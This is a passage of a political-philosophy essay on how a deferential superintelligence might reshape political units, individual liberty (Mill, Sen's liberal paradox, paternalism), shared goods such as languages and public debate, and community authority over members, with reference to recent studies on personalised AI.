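Recent writers on AI and the state have mostly discussed how strong governments will be, and only some of their predictions concern the size of political units. Bullock and colleagues borrow the idea of a "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that free societies last only while the state and society remain roughly balanced. AGI could push a country out of the corridor by giving the state unprecedented power to watch and control people, or by making companies and private groups so capable that the state can no longer govern them.

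A small state could become despotic and a large one could fall apart, so neither outcome determines how large political units would be. But Bullock and colleagues also expect control to centralise if AGI systems obey their owners and governments do not deliberately create ways for many people to take part. Centralised control would make large units more dangerous even where they were efficient. They suggest experimenting extensively with AI in democracy, ideally at the local level, where a failure would do less damage.

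Samuel Hammond's *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) made an earlier, more specific forecast of what happens if the American government barely adapts to AI. Private services gradually replace public ones, neighbourhoods buy their own drones, and by the 2040s many cities have turned themselves into something like company towns. Cheap energy and robots let places make more of what they need. Elsewhere, strong states use AI to conquer failed neighbours. The forecast therefore includes both smaller and larger political units, depending on how well each government uses the technology.

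One of his own examples shows why calling this fragmentation can be misleading. Before ride-hailing apps, each city regulated its own taxis. In New York, taxis' share of trips fell from about 90 percent to about 10 percent in five years, and the power to set many of the rules passed from a public commission to competing companies. Those companies operate in many cities, so the rules came from further away than before. If private companies ran policing or schooling, a neighbourhood might appear to govern itself while its choices depended on one supplier's software.

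The Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) explores an unlikely but severe case in which AGI radically concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. Goldstein and Salib are more hopeful in *Liberalism Forever* (2026), where they defend markets and democracy even in a future with transformative AI and space colonisation. They think predictions of permanent catastrophe underestimate the institutions that have helped liberal societies survive despite similar warnings.

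In Hammond's forecast, governments, companies and private groups compete using their own AI, and the outcome determines the size of political units. A single superintelligence that deferred to people would remove much of that competition. A city could stay independent without an army, and a large country could stay together without watching its provinces. Both would depend on the superintelligence continuing to defer to the right people, and a city that had given up its army could do little if that changed.

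## Which choices belong to the individual alone?

A government of any size may want to make decisions that ought to belong to one person. A village that has won control of its own dam could also decide what its residents read. Subsidiarity favours leaving decisions to the individual, the most local level, but others can rebut that presumption. Many philosophers think some personal choices deserve firmer protection.

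### Mill's principle

The best-known defence of such protection is the harm principle, which John Stuart Mill set out in *On Liberty*. It holds that society may use force or the pressure of public opinion against an adult only to prevent harm to other people. "His own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." Others may argue with him, plead with him or avoid his company, but not compel him.

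The principle protects self-regarding choices, which directly affect only the chooser and people whose consent is, in Mill's words, "free, voluntary, and undeceived."

Mill knew the objection that no choice affects only the person who makes it. A man who ruins his health hurts the people who love him or depend on him, does less for society and may lead others to copy him. Mill accepted most of this, though he thought the man's example would mostly put others off. He replied that society should respond to the duty a person breaks. If a man drinks away the money that should have fed his family, the law may punish him for failing his family, and he would be just as guilty if he had put the money into a prudent investment. Nobody should be punished simply for being drunk, but a policeman should be punished for being drunk on duty. When conduct breaks no specific duty and does no perceptible hurt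 to any particular person, society can tolerate it for the sake of freedom.

This answer works fairly well for the woman who wants a superintelligence to erase her painful memories. If she were the only witness to an assault, society could make her wait until after the trial, because Mill says it may compel people to give evidence in court. After that, she could decide for herself, even if her sister objected.

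### Sincere majorities

Mill thought a majority could be dangerous without being malicious. He believed majorities were more often right than wrong about people's duties to one another, because there they are judging how some conduct would affect themselves. But when they make rules about private conduct, they are judging what is good for somebody else, or merely expressing their own distaste. Mill's examples include a Muslim majority that bans pork out of real disgust, the Spaniards of his time, most of whom sincerely believed that any worship except the Catholic kind offended God, and the Puritans, who were also sincere when they suppressed music and dancing.

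Adding up preferences can have the same result even if nobody feels strongly. Suppose reading a certain novel is worth $100 to a man, and a million strangers would each pay a tenth of a cent to stop him. Their objections come to $1,000, ten times what the book is worth to him. Today these faint wishes have no effect because nobody adds them up. A superintelligence that tried to satisfy everyone's preferences could add them all up, and the more completely it did so, the less the man's own wishes would matter.

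Mill replies to this sort of counting in *On Liberty*. He says there is "no parity" between a person's feeling for his own opinion and the feeling of someone who is offended by it, any more than between an owner's desire to keep his purse and a thief's desire to take it. The comparison is convincing only if we already know who owns the purse. So someone has to settle which choices belong to the individual before a superintelligence starts weighing preferences.

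### One book and two readers

The economist Amartya Sen found a conflict that doesn't depend on majorities. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), he imagined a society of two men, a prude and a lewd reader, with one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel famous for its sex scenes. Either man can read it, or it can go unread.

| | Likes best | Likes second best | Likes least |
|---|---|---|---|
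| The prude | Nobody reads it | The prude reads it | The lewd man reads it |
| The lewd man | The prude reads it | The lewd man reads it | Nobody reads it |

The prude would rather suffer through the book himself than let the lewd man enjoy it. The lewd man would enjoy reading it but would enjoy making the prude read it even more.

Sen asks this society to respect two principles. The first is a very small amount of personal liberty, which gives each of at least two people the last word on one choice between outcomes, for instance two that differ only in what that person reads. The other is the Pareto principle, under which society must prefer one outcome to another whenever everybody does. We can compare the outcomes two at a time:

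1. If the choice is between the lewd man reading the book and nobody reading it, only the lewd man's reading is at stake. He wants to read it, so "the lewd man reads" ranks above "nobody reads."
2. If the choice is between nobody reading it and the prude reading it, only the prude's reading is at stake. He doesn't want to, so "nobody reads" ranks above "the prude reads."
3. Both men prefer "the prude reads" to "the lewd man reads," so the Pareto principle ranks it higher.

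The result is a cycle:

lewd man reads > nobody reads > prude reads > lewd man reads.

Sen proved that no rule for turning individual rankings into a social choice can respect two principles for every possible set of rankings. One is that at least two people each have the final say over some personal choice, and the other is that society ranks one outcome above another whenever everyone does. For some sets of rankings, whichever outcome society picks, another is better under one of these principles.

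If people told a superintelligence to let everyone decide about their own life, and never to choose an outcome if everybody would prefer a different one, it could not obey both instructions in this case. However intelligent it was, the two would still contradict each other. Understanding better how each man sees the situation might not help either. Mapping Ignorance, a popular science blog, describes a later proof by the philosopher Hun Chung that the conflict can still arise when people understand the same events in different ways.

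The legal scholar Farber argues that the Pareto principle has no deep connection with personal freedom. Libertarians want people to get what they choose, while defenders of the Pareto principle want them to get what they would or should have chosen. If a superintelligence made the prude read the book, both men would prefer that outcome to the lewd man reading it, even though neither had chosen it. Yudkowsky's proposal to act on predicted choices also risks imposing outcomes that people have not chosen.

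The paradox arises only when people have preferences about each other's lives. Sen hoped that they would learn to respect each other's personal choices, but the reader's freedom would then depend on his neighbours' goodwill. This is a particular problem for republican theories, which define freedom as not being subject to someone else's arbitrary power. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* shows that a version of Sen's paradox arises in these theories and is hard to avoid just by assuming that people have convenient preferences.

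### Ways out of the paradox

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin separated personal preferences, which concern a person's own life, from external preferences, which concern what other people do or receive, and wanted to leave the external ones out of the count. If only personal preferences count, the prude doesn't want to read the book and the lewd man does, so the lewd man gets it. The economist John Harsanyi proposed excluding hostile preferences, such as those based on envy, malice or sadism. This narrower exclusion would not be enough if the prude sincerely wanted to protect the lewd man from a bad book, and the lewd man sincerely thought reading it would do the prude good.

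Dworkin thought that ordinary democracy could not separate people's preferences about their own lives from their preferences about other people's lives, which was one of his reasons for protecting individual rights. A superintelligence might separate them better, but many wishes are mixed. A mother may want her adult son to stop gambling both because she loves him and because she pays his rent. The superintelligence would also have to disregard sincere moral convictions about how others should live, which is hard to reconcile with deferring to the people who hold them.

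Nozick preferred to exclude protected choices from collective decisions, so that rights settle certain facts first and the group chooses only among the outcomes that remain. The prude's right to refuse the book rules out his reading it, and the lewd man's right to read it rules out the book going unread. The only outcome left is that the lewd man reads it, so there is nothing to vote on. The superintelligence would not have to examine anyone's motives, but it would need a list of protected choices before it consulted anybody.

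*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) takes a related position. It rejects aligning one powerful system with humanity's combined preferences and proposes many systems, each following norms people have agreed on for its role. A single superintelligence could apply this idea by following different norms in different roles. As the woman's doctor, it would follow the norms for doctors, under which strangers' opinions about her memories would not count.

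Under Nozick's solution, the lewd man reads the book, although both men would have preferred the prude to read it. The philosopher Allan Gibbard avoided this in 1974 by allowing people to waive their rights. The prude could promise to read the book if the lewd man promised not to. In Gibbard's formal version, the prude doesn't have to promise. If the prude used his right to refuse, the lewd man would use his own right to read, which is the outcome the prude likes least. The prude's right therefore lapses, and he reads the book.

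A superintelligence could calculate such waivers for billions of people without asking any of them. There is good reason to forbid this, since a man may wish that his neighbour read something else and still think he has no business bargaining over it. The superintelligence should honour only the agreements that people actually make. Even then, it would have to watch both the prude and the lewd man in private to check that the prude was really reading and that the lewd man had no second copy.

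In 1992 the economists Wulf Gaertner, Prasanta Pattanaik and Kotaro Suzumura objected that Sen had misdescribed rights. They argued that a right permits certain moves, as the rules of a game do, without guaranteeing any particular result. Suppose Ann and Ben each own a white shirt and a blue one. Ann wants to match Ben, and Ben wants to differ from her. Ann would most like both to wear white, and next both to wear blue. Her worst outcome is to wear white while he wears blue. She doesn't know what he will wear, so she wears blue to avoid that outcome, and he wears white. She would have preferred to wear white as well, so on Sen's definition society has denied her the last word on her own shirt, even though nobody interfered with her choice.

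If rights are permitted moves, the rules of the game matter. Suppose one man can read the book or pass it to the other, who can then read it or throw it away. If the prude chooses first, he reads it because he knows the lewd man would read it if he passed it on. If the lewd man chooses first, he reads it because he knows the prude would throw it away. Each man uses only his permitted moves, but the order determines who reads. A superintelligence that knew both men's preferences would know who would read the book when it set the order, so people would have to set the order themselves or draw lots.

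| Way out | Who reads the book | What the superintelligence would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore preferences about other people's lives | The lewd man | Sort everyone's wishes into personal and external ones |
| Treat rights as limits on collective choice | The lewd man | Follow a list of protected choices before consulting anyone |
| Let people waive their rights | The prude, if both agree | Obtain real consent and enforce private bargains |
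| Define rights as permitted moves | Whoever chooses first | Protect the moves and leave the rules to people |

The safest arrangement is probably to use Nozick's limits and allow the waivers that people expressly make. This would sometimes leave everyone with a result they liked less, but the loss is often not worth worrying about. In another of Gibbard's examples, two neighbours hate each other so much that each would gladly live in an ugly house if the other had to live in one too. If each paints freely, each gets their favourite colour, though both would have preferred the two ugly houses. Few people would think a superintelligence had failed them by leaving the houses alone. The superintelligence could still ignore external preferences when the group does have to decide something. For example, it might compensate the villagers for the festival's noise but not for their disapproval of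 dancing.

### What the protected sphere should contain

Mill protects freedom of conscience, thought, feeling and opinion, along with the freedom to publish opinions, which he considers almost as important. He also protects people's tastes and plans of life, and their freedom to join with others for any purpose that harms no one. He sums up part of this by calling each person sovereign over "his own body and mind."

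Control over one's body includes the right to refuse a treatment as well as to ask for one, within limits that protect others from harms such as infection. The mind needed less protection in Mill's day because nobody could directly read or change another person's thoughts. If a superintelligence could do either, the freedom to hold an opinion would have to include a right to refuse both.

Private information is missing from Mill's list. A superintelligence would need to know a great deal about people to carry out their choices, so secrecy alone could not protect them. It might use what it knew about a woman to serve her, but tell nobody else without her permission, including her employer and the village elders. The right to control private information is less purely individual than the right to control one's body, because much information concerns several people, as when a woman's diary describes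 her sister or her genes reveal something about her sister's.

Associating with someone requires their consent, so the individual has a right to ask and to refuse, but no right to be accepted. Mill held that people may avoid a man whose conduct they dislike, but may not make a show of avoiding him.

People would also need access to whatever their protected choices require. When some American states banned the sale of alcohol, supporters said the bans regulated trade, which affects other people. Mill answered that the state might just as well forbid a man to drink wine as deliberately make it impossible for him to get any. If a superintelligence were the only means of erasing memories, a vote to stop it from offering the service would ban erasing them. One remedy would be to give everyone an equal share of the superintelligence's time to use for their own affairs without the majority's approval.

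### Protecting adults from themselves

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines paternalism as interfering with people against their will on the ground that they will be better off. A superintelligence that deferred to people would not do this on its own initiative, but a majority could ask it to enforce a rule against smoking or climbing without a rope. It could probably enforce such a rule completely, which human police could never do.

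Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, finds two kinds of argument in Mill against paternalistic rules. One is utilitarian and can support only a presumption against interference. Mill thought that ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, and that when the public interferes in private life, it usually interferes wrongly and in the wrong place. A superintelligence could undermine this argument if it predicted individuals well, which present AI systems are far from able to do.

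The other argument rests on the absolute value of free choice. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, describes a similar appeal to a right of autonomy that paternalism violates even when its consequences are good. The argument would still apply to a superintelligence that never made a mistake. Some people reject it because they see no reason to let someone come to harm when the harm is easy to prevent. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also considers that making one's own decisions may be part of a person's good. If it is, someone who is healthier but no longer decides for herself has also lost something.

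Soft paternalism is a compromise that allows interference only to find out whether a person is acting voluntarily and knows the facts. In the standard example, which comes from Mill, a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him. A passer-by may seize him, because he does not want to fall into the river. Once he knows the danger, he may decide for himself whether to cross. A superintelligence could warn almost anyone in time and in their own language, so it would rarely have to restrain anyone.

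Weak paternalism goes further, allowing others to correct the means a person chooses but not her ends. If a driver values safety above convenience, the state may make her wear a seatbelt. This seems modest when a government does it for a few matters of life and death, but people often choose poor means to their ends, and a superintelligence could notice every instance. It could replace a man's lunch because he wants to be healthy and cancel his evening out because he wants to pass an exam, without questioning his aims.

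People could choose their own protections. One defence of paternalism is that we would all agree to certain rules, such as a short delay for anyone who attempts suicide while depressed, if we thought about our weaknesses in advance. Governments have to guess what people would agree to and apply one rule to everyone. A superintelligence could ask each adult which protections they want, so a gambler could have it block his bets while his neighbour remained free to gamble.

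### Choices that bind a later self

The gambler's request restricts what he can do later, and some such restrictions are too severe to allow. In *On Liberty*, Mill argues that the law should not enforce a contract by which someone sells himself into slavery. We normally leave people's choices alone partly because a person who chooses something, and stays with it, shows that he can at least endure it. A slave can't leave, so his staying isn't evidence of this. He has also given up all his future freedom, which was the reason for respecting his choice.

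Marriages, mortgages and religious vows also restrict people's futures, but people can usually break them if they accept the consequences. If a superintelligence enforced them perfectly, a much smaller promise could come close to slavery. A man of 20 might ask it to keep him in the religious valley for life, and at 40 find that he could not leave, however much he regretted his choice or argued against it. One solution would be to let people cancel, after a delay, any restriction they had placed on themselves. A delay of thirty days would keep the gambler from cancelling his restriction on a bad night and still allow the man of 40 to leave.

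The woman who erases her memories also removes the evidence that might make her regret the decision, so being content afterwards doesn't show that she chose well. The superintelligence could keep a sealed copy and ask her beforehand when, if ever, it should offer the memories back. She might want no copy, because knowing about it would spoil her relief. Mill's reasoning would probably allow her to refuse one, as long as she understood what she was doing, because she would give up part of her past but remain free to change the rest of her life.

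### Advice that is hard to resist

Mill thought that people should be free to advise others to do whatever they are free to do. He left unsettled whether this freedom extends to advisers who profit from their advice, such as the keeper of a gambling house. A company that earned more whenever people followed its superintelligence's advice would be in the same position, but would know its customers much better.

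An adviser with nothing to gain could still have too much influence. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defend "nudges," which change how choices appear without removing any of them. A cafeteria that puts fruit at eye level leads students to eat more of it. They point out that the food has to go somewhere, so the cafeteria will influence students however it arranges the shelves. But a cafeteria nudges everyone in the same way, and a student who wants cake can easily reach for it. A superintelligence could find the words most likely to sway a particular person at a given moment.

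A superintelligence might be able to persuade a woman to erase her memories with one honest presentation of the facts and to keep them with another. Both presentations would meet Mill's requirement that consent be free of deception. But her decision would depend on which one the superintelligence chose, so it could hardly claim to be deferring to her.

A superintelligence could test whether a person's choice is settled by making the best case for each side, on separate days and in a different order, and seeing whether she reached the same answer. If her answer kept changing with the presentation, she would not yet have a settled choice for it to carry out. She might then talk to friends, wait a year or ask it not to advise her at all. Mill said that people may press their advice on someone who doesn't want it. That is reasonable between people, who can ignore one another, but probably too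 permissive for a superintelligence.

### The case against a fixed sphere

Nozick's solution needs a list of protected choices, and Mill does not explain how to make one without a collective decision. He says that people must not injure the interests that society treats as rights, whether by law or by "tacit understanding." So society decides what counts as an injury, and therefore what is left to the individual. One campaigner for banning alcohol claimed that the drink trade invaded his "social rights" by creating disorder and surrounding him with dangers. Mill called this principle monstrous because it would justify any restriction, but he could not object to the appeal to rights itself, since his own account relies on them.

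Mill restricted his principle to people with mature faculties. He excluded what he called "backward states of society" and defended despotism over "barbarians" if it improved them. A majority could use the same reasoning today by arguing that all adults are like children beside a superintelligence. The best reply is that the standard should be ordinary human understanding, however much cleverer the ruler is. Mill uses this standard elsewhere, but he didn't apply it to the people Britain ruled.

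Some private choices also cause harm only when many people make them. Mill accepted that the law might guarantee a weekly day of rest, because people who work on that day can force others to work too. He rejected bans on Sunday amusements, which force nobody to do anything. A treatment that let people live without sleep would create a similar problem. If 100 people apply for ten jobs, each has a 10 percent chance on average. An applicant who takes the treatment and works through the night improves her chances. If all 100 do the same, the average chance is still 10 percent, and everyone has lost their sleep. Following Mill's example, society could stop employers from rewarding night work while leaving people free to take the treatment for their own enjoyment.

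These cases suggest that the list must be open to change, but that it should be harder for the majority to remove a protection than to add one. Anyone who wanted to remove one could also be required to identify a harm to other people, and disgust would not be enough. Even a well-drawn list would not prevent every loss. If all the residents of a town erased their memories of a flood, each would be exercising a right over her own mind. The superintelligence could still warn them when the river rose. But they would no longer hold the yearly memorial that had brought them together, and no resident could bring it back alone.

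## Which goods cannot be divided among individuals?

No resident could restore the flood memorial by herself, but a superintelligence might offer her a simulated town where everyone remembered the flood and gathered every year. She could live there while her real neighbours carried on without the memorial. If a superintelligence could provide such a substitute for everything anyone wanted, communities would have very little left to decide.

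### A universe for each person

In *Personal Universes* (2019), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, proposes an arrangement of this kind. The usual plan for aligning an AI with humanity is to learn each person's values, merge them into something everyone could accept, and build a system that acts on the result. Yampolskiy thinks the merging is probably impossible, because philosophers and voting theorists keep finding that it sacrifices somebody's interests. He would instead have each person live in a simulated universe that a superintelligence continually adjusts to that person's own extrapolated volition.

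The owner of a universe could be a king or a slave, face dangers matched to his skill as in a video game, and undo choices he regretted. He could enter as a software copy of himself, or keep his body and let robots look after it. The other inhabitants would be "non-playing characters," figures controlled by software. Yampolskiy also thinks it would probably be best if people forgot that their world was simulated, so that they would not come to feel that only their own minds were real.

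Giving each person their own universe would end many disputes. Sen's prude could live in a universe without *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, and the lewd man's universe could include an imitation prude who reads it with distaste. The parents in the religious valley could have schools without AI tutors. But their children, as people, would also have their own universes, so the pupils in those schools would be software.

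Yampolskiy's proposal assumes that the superintelligence can learn each person's values accurately and that nobody can tell their simulated universe from reality. A superintelligence would have to run the physical world and allocate computing power, so the universes could not be fully independent. Yampolskiy accepts that some people might try to sabotage other people's universes, and that nobody knows how living in a "fake" world would affect human well-being.

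He claims that the arrangement would be better for everyone except people who want others' values to be served less well. That exception is too narrow, because it covers a man who enjoys his neighbour's misery but not a mother who wants to bring up her own son. She wishes her son nothing but good, yet her universe would contain only a figure that resembles him.

### Clean air and conversation

Economists call a good public when nobody can be excluded from it and one person's use leaves no less for others. Clean air is the standard example. People usually have to act together to get it, but it would benefit each person just as much if nobody else breathed it. A personal universe could therefore supply clean air without any loss.

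The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor argued in *Irreducibly Social Goods* that some goods, such as a language or a culture, are good for us together, and that we cannot fully explain their value by what each person gets from them. *Charles Taylor and the Possibility of Individualism about Identity* (Keba 2010) contrasts these goods with national defence. A country has to provide defence for all its citizens at once, but the value of defence is "decomposable" because we can fully explain it by what each citizen gets.

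Two legal philosophers made a similar distinction. In 1988 Denise Réaume described "participatory goods," which people produce and enjoy in the same activity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights*, their distinguishing feature among public goods is that nobody can enjoy them unless others do too. In *Can communal goods be human rights?* (1987), Jeremy Waldron considered whether people could have rights to such things as peace and economic development. One of his examples was the conviviality of a party. A guest who stays after everyone else has gone home can still enjoy the food and music, but not the conviviality.

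Goods like these are shared goods, which exist only because people have them together. Nobody has to plan them. Marmor (2001) points out in *Do We Have a Right to Common Goods?* that most of them grow out of what people do for other reasons, as a language does.

### What a private copy would lack

Suppose 200 people still speak the valley's old dialect, and a superintelligence gives one of them a simulated valley where everybody speaks it perfectly. The copy would have every word and rhyme, and probably better speakers, but only one person would be talking, and software would supply the rest. Taylor uses a distinction from the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure to describe how a living language works. Every remark gets its meaning from the language as a whole, and the language survives and changes only through people's remarks. Morauta (2005), in *Rights and Participatory Goods*, adds that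 when people speak their native language to each other, the talking is at least part of the good of having that language, as well as a means of producing it, so the copy would lack part of that good.

Speakers who leave for a private copy of the valley also affect those who stay. If 50 of the dialect's 200 speakers left, each of the remaining 150 would lose about a quarter of the people she could speak it with. The 50 would have wronged nobody, since no one has a right to another person's company, but their departure would bring the dialect closer to dying out, even though they left to speak it more.

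A public debate is harder to copy, because it leads to a decision that people have to live with together. If 300 residents each attended a private simulation of the valley's meeting about its empty mill, they might reach 300 different decisions about the same building. The simulation would be a good rehearsal, because the simulated neighbours could make every objection that the real ones would, perhaps more clearly. But the real neighbours would not have heard each resident's reasons or had a chance to change her mind.

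People at a meeting also learn what everybody else has heard. If an engineer announces that the mill's roof is unsafe, each resident knows that the others know it, and they can plan together. If an AI system told each resident a different set of facts chosen to suit her, residents would lose this shared knowledge even if every fact was true.

The value of other people's regard depends even more on who gives it. Keba traces to Hegel an idea that Taylor shares, that people need others to recognise them as the kind of person they are trying to be, such as a good mother. A singer wants the audience to like her, and their applause means something because they could have stayed silent. A simulated audience could stay silent too, but it would do so when the system had calculated that a bad night would be good for her. Its response would still be a service to her, not an opinion of her singing.

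### The reductionist's objection

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas denies that any good belongs irreducibly to a group. As Keba reports his argument, groups have no interests apart from their members' interests, and each person enjoys a good individually, even when enjoying it with others. On this view, the value of a language is just its value to each speaker.

Much of this is true, and defenders of shared goods can accept it. Marmor says that a party's conviviality is good for the guests, not for the party. Keba thinks Kukathas's criticism does not apply to Taylor, because Taylor agrees that goods are good for individuals. Taylor claims that we cannot understand the value of some goods to individuals if we study each person in isolation.

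Suppose two friends each value an evening of singing duets at $50. All $100 of that value goes to individuals, as Kukathas would insist, but neither friend can receive her share unless the other takes part. Whether a good can be provided to each person separately, rather than whether its value can be counted that way, is what matters when a superintelligence is deciding whose instructions to follow.

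The reductionist could reply that duets are only a means, and that a superintelligence could find another way to make the friends equally happy. In the university teaching notes *Charles Taylor, Philosophical Arguments*, Rothfork explains why Taylor rejects this. People learn what music has to offer by giving years to it, and those years change what they want, so they can't describe the benefit beforehand and then look for the most efficient way to get it. This is less convincing against a superintelligence that could predict how a musician would feel after twenty years. But it would still be predicting the pleasure of playing with other people, which differs from an equal amount of another pleasure.

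Keba has a different objection. Taylor values culture because people need it to make choices, but culture itself depends on natural facts. For example, people could not think of death as a merciful release if they did not die. Keba therefore finds it arbitrary to stop at culture and treat it as the basis of choice. This weakens Taylor's case for the autonomy of places such as Quebec. It does not affect the narrower point about copies, which depends only on some activities taking more than one person.

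### Would simulated companions do?

An engineer might accept that friendship takes two and offer to simulate the other friend. Yampolskiy imagines a test in which people try to work out whether their surroundings, including everyone they meet, are real. If a woman taking this test could not tell that her friends were simulated, it is hard to say what she would notice missing.

Whether anyone is fond of her depends on whether the friends have experiences. Yampolskiy seems to intend that they don't, since he compares them to philosophical zombies, which behave like people but feel nothing. In that case, she would be mistaken in feeling loved. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick asks whether we would plug into a machine that could give us any experience we liked. He thought most of us would want to do certain things, not just feel as if we had. If some people would be content with the feeling,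 a superintelligence that defers to people should let them have it, but it should not make them forget where they are, because then they could never reconsider.

If the simulated friends do have experiences, they are people in the sense that matters here. The universe then has several inhabitants, who may want different things, and the superintelligence must again reconcile their values. Designing the friends to want only what the owner wants would avoid conflict but make them servants.

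Yampolskiy would also allow two or more real people to share a universe if they accept a common set of values. Each would get a world that suits them a little less well, and they would have a "divorce" option. Sharing would restore friendship, but it would also bring back most of the disagreements his scheme was meant to avoid. If the valley's residents shared a universe, for example, they would soon disagree about its schools. Divorce would raise new questions too. A husband might ask for a simulated copy of his former wife to keep him company, and the superintelligence could hardly make one without asking her.

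### What personalised AI does to common knowledge

Current AI systems already adapt their answers to the person asking, which is a very mild form of a private world. Researchers have studied whether this leaves people with less in common.

*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Sharma and colleagues, which found that personalised models increased selective exposure, people's tendency to look for material that agrees with them. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), which examines how ChatGPT's answers vary with the political orientation it infers, notes that search systems built on language models can have this effect even when their designers intended them to be neutral. Users can cause it themselves by asking leading questions.

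Other experiments point the opposite way. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyses click records from an experiment *The Washington Post* ran on its own readers. It reports that AI search spread readers' collective attention more widely and also increased the information they had in common. This is encouraging, but these readers all used one newspaper, and people who get their news from a general-purpose assistant would start with less in common.

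*AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) reports an experiment in which people discussed controversial political topics in small groups over several rounds while an AI system suggested messages. For 182 participants the suggestions were designed for the individual, and for 188 they took account of the person's relationship with the group. The relationship-based suggestions kept conversation positive even in groups whose members disagreed. But in both conditions, there was no detectable correlation between how much people used the suggestions and the change in how far their opinions were from those around them (−0.05 and 0.10). The researchers take this as a sign that the AI affected the network of conversations as a whole. If so, testing an assistant on one user at a time could miss its effect on public debate.

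Giving everybody the same answer can also keep them from finding a better one. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026) simulates a community of researchers who consult a single AI tool, which always recommends the methods of whoever is doing best. The simulation counts the choices on which researchers' methods differ. If a method consisted of ten choices, two researchers might differ on four of them at first and on none after both had copied the leader. The leader's method may only be the best so far, and nobody would be trying anything that could beat it.

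*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for personalising models rather than aggregating everyone's preferences, but warns that if everyone used a different model, shared reality might erode and people would have less to deliberate about. It therefore proposes a compromise, "bounded personalization with explicit diversity constraints."

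A diversity constraint needs a measure. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025), which is concerned with AI models whose output narrows over time, uses one from ecology called Hill-Shannon diversity. Applied to what people read, it is

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of all reading that goes to source i. D is the number of equally popular sources that would be just as diverse. The table applies it to 1,000 people who all read the same amount.

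| What each person reads | Effective number of sources (D) | Pairs of people who have read something in common |
|---|---|---|
| One paper, the same for everyone | 1 | All |
| A private paper written for that person | 1,000 | None |
| Half the common paper, half a private one | 63 | All |

The private papers score highest for diversity, so a rule that required only diversity would permit complete isolation. A sensible limit would also require that people have some sources in common. The arrangement in the third row meets both requirements, and under it the readers of the *Post* could have had both more variety and more in common.

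For the valley's mill, this could mean giving every resident the same facts and the same arguments for each option before the meeting. The superintelligence could still simplify them for one resident and translate them for another. Anything the residents don't have to decide together could be as personal as they liked.

### Whose goods are they?

Réaume held that only groups can have rights to shared goods, because no individual can have such a good alone. Morauta disagrees, because the idea of a right allows one person to have a claim that others take part. But he doubts that anyone's interest in speaking her native language is strong enough to oblige others to speak it with her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a reason to be wary of such individual rights. If one citizen alone had a right that his nation govern itself, he would have a say over his compatriots' lives that they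 did not have themselves.

The group has only a limited claim on outsiders. Marmor argues that nobody has a duty to value a minority's culture, because people should be free to decide what they value. The minority can claim the material conditions it needs to keep its culture going. Réaume likewise wanted outsiders to leave a linguistic minority alone and perhaps to help it with resources. The 200 speakers could ask a superintelligence to provide schools and books in their dialect, but not to make their neighbours love it. Whether they could pressure their own children is a harder question, which concerns a community's power over its members.

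The size of the group has mattered because of cost. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that a group can have a right to something even when no single member's interest would justify the burden on others. For example, a city may owe all its pedestrians safe walkways that it would not owe to one. By this reasoning, 200 speakers of a language might be too few to justify a school today, but 20 might be enough if a superintelligence could run the school for almost nothing.

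Different goods also belong to different groups. The dialect belongs to its speakers, including those who have moved to the city. The debate about the mill belongs to the residents who will live with the result, whatever language they speak. The duets belong to two friends. Hoipkemier (2018) finds the same view in Catholic thought, where a common good is always something a particular community aims to achieve together, and different communities have quite different common goods.

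All of humanity is seldom the right group to decide about such goods. It shares very few practices, and it has no more right than the hermit to choose the valley's hymns. The clearest exception is a debate about something that will bind everyone, such as whether anybody may launch self-replicating probes. People everywhere would need some of the same facts for that debate, as the residents do before their meeting. Humanity could not keep the dialect alive by voting for it. If its speakers gave it up, a superintelligence could store every recording and teach the dialect to anyone who asked, but it would become a living language again only if some of those people began to use it with one another.

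## How far may a community bind its minorities, dissenters and children?

The 200 speakers of a valley's dialect may reasonably ask outsiders to leave them alone and to help pay for a school. If the outsiders agree, the elders who run the school choose what every child in the valley reads, and a parent who dislikes their choice has nobody outside to appeal to. Protecting the valley from its neighbours therefore also gives the elders more power over their own people. This usually affects women, dissenters and children most, because they had the least say to begin with.

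An internal restriction is a rule by which a community limits its own members' freedom, such as a dress code or a ban on marrying outsiders. Philosophers disagree about which of these rules outsiders should tolerate, and much of the argument is about whether a member who hates a rule can leave.

### Toleration, exit and shared authority

The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka would accept the valley's protection from outsiders but not the elders' power over its members. In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), he argues that a minority should not lose its culture merely because the majority can outvote it or buy up its land. He values a culture because it gives people meaningful options. Internal restrictions, such as a ban on questioning the community's customs, limit those options, so he rejects them.

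But a single rule can both protect a community from outsiders and restrict its own members. If an Indigenous community bars the sale of its land to outsiders, no member can sell or mortgage her own plot to them. Kymlicka accepts this restriction as a by-product of the protection. The valley's ban on AI tutors is harder to classify, because it keeps an outside influence out of the school and also stops a child who wants an AI tutor from having one.

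Kymlicka also thinks outsiders should treat a self-governing minority much as they would a foreign country. They may criticise its rules and support its reformers, but should rarely use force to override those rules. He makes exceptions for gross abuses such as slavery.

Chandran Kukathas would tolerate much more. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he pictures communities as islands in a sea of mutual toleration, where no authority is entitled to correct how any of them lives. People must be free to leave, but a community need not make leaving easy. He accepts that some communities would leave children illiterate, enforce arranged marriages or refuse conventional medicine.

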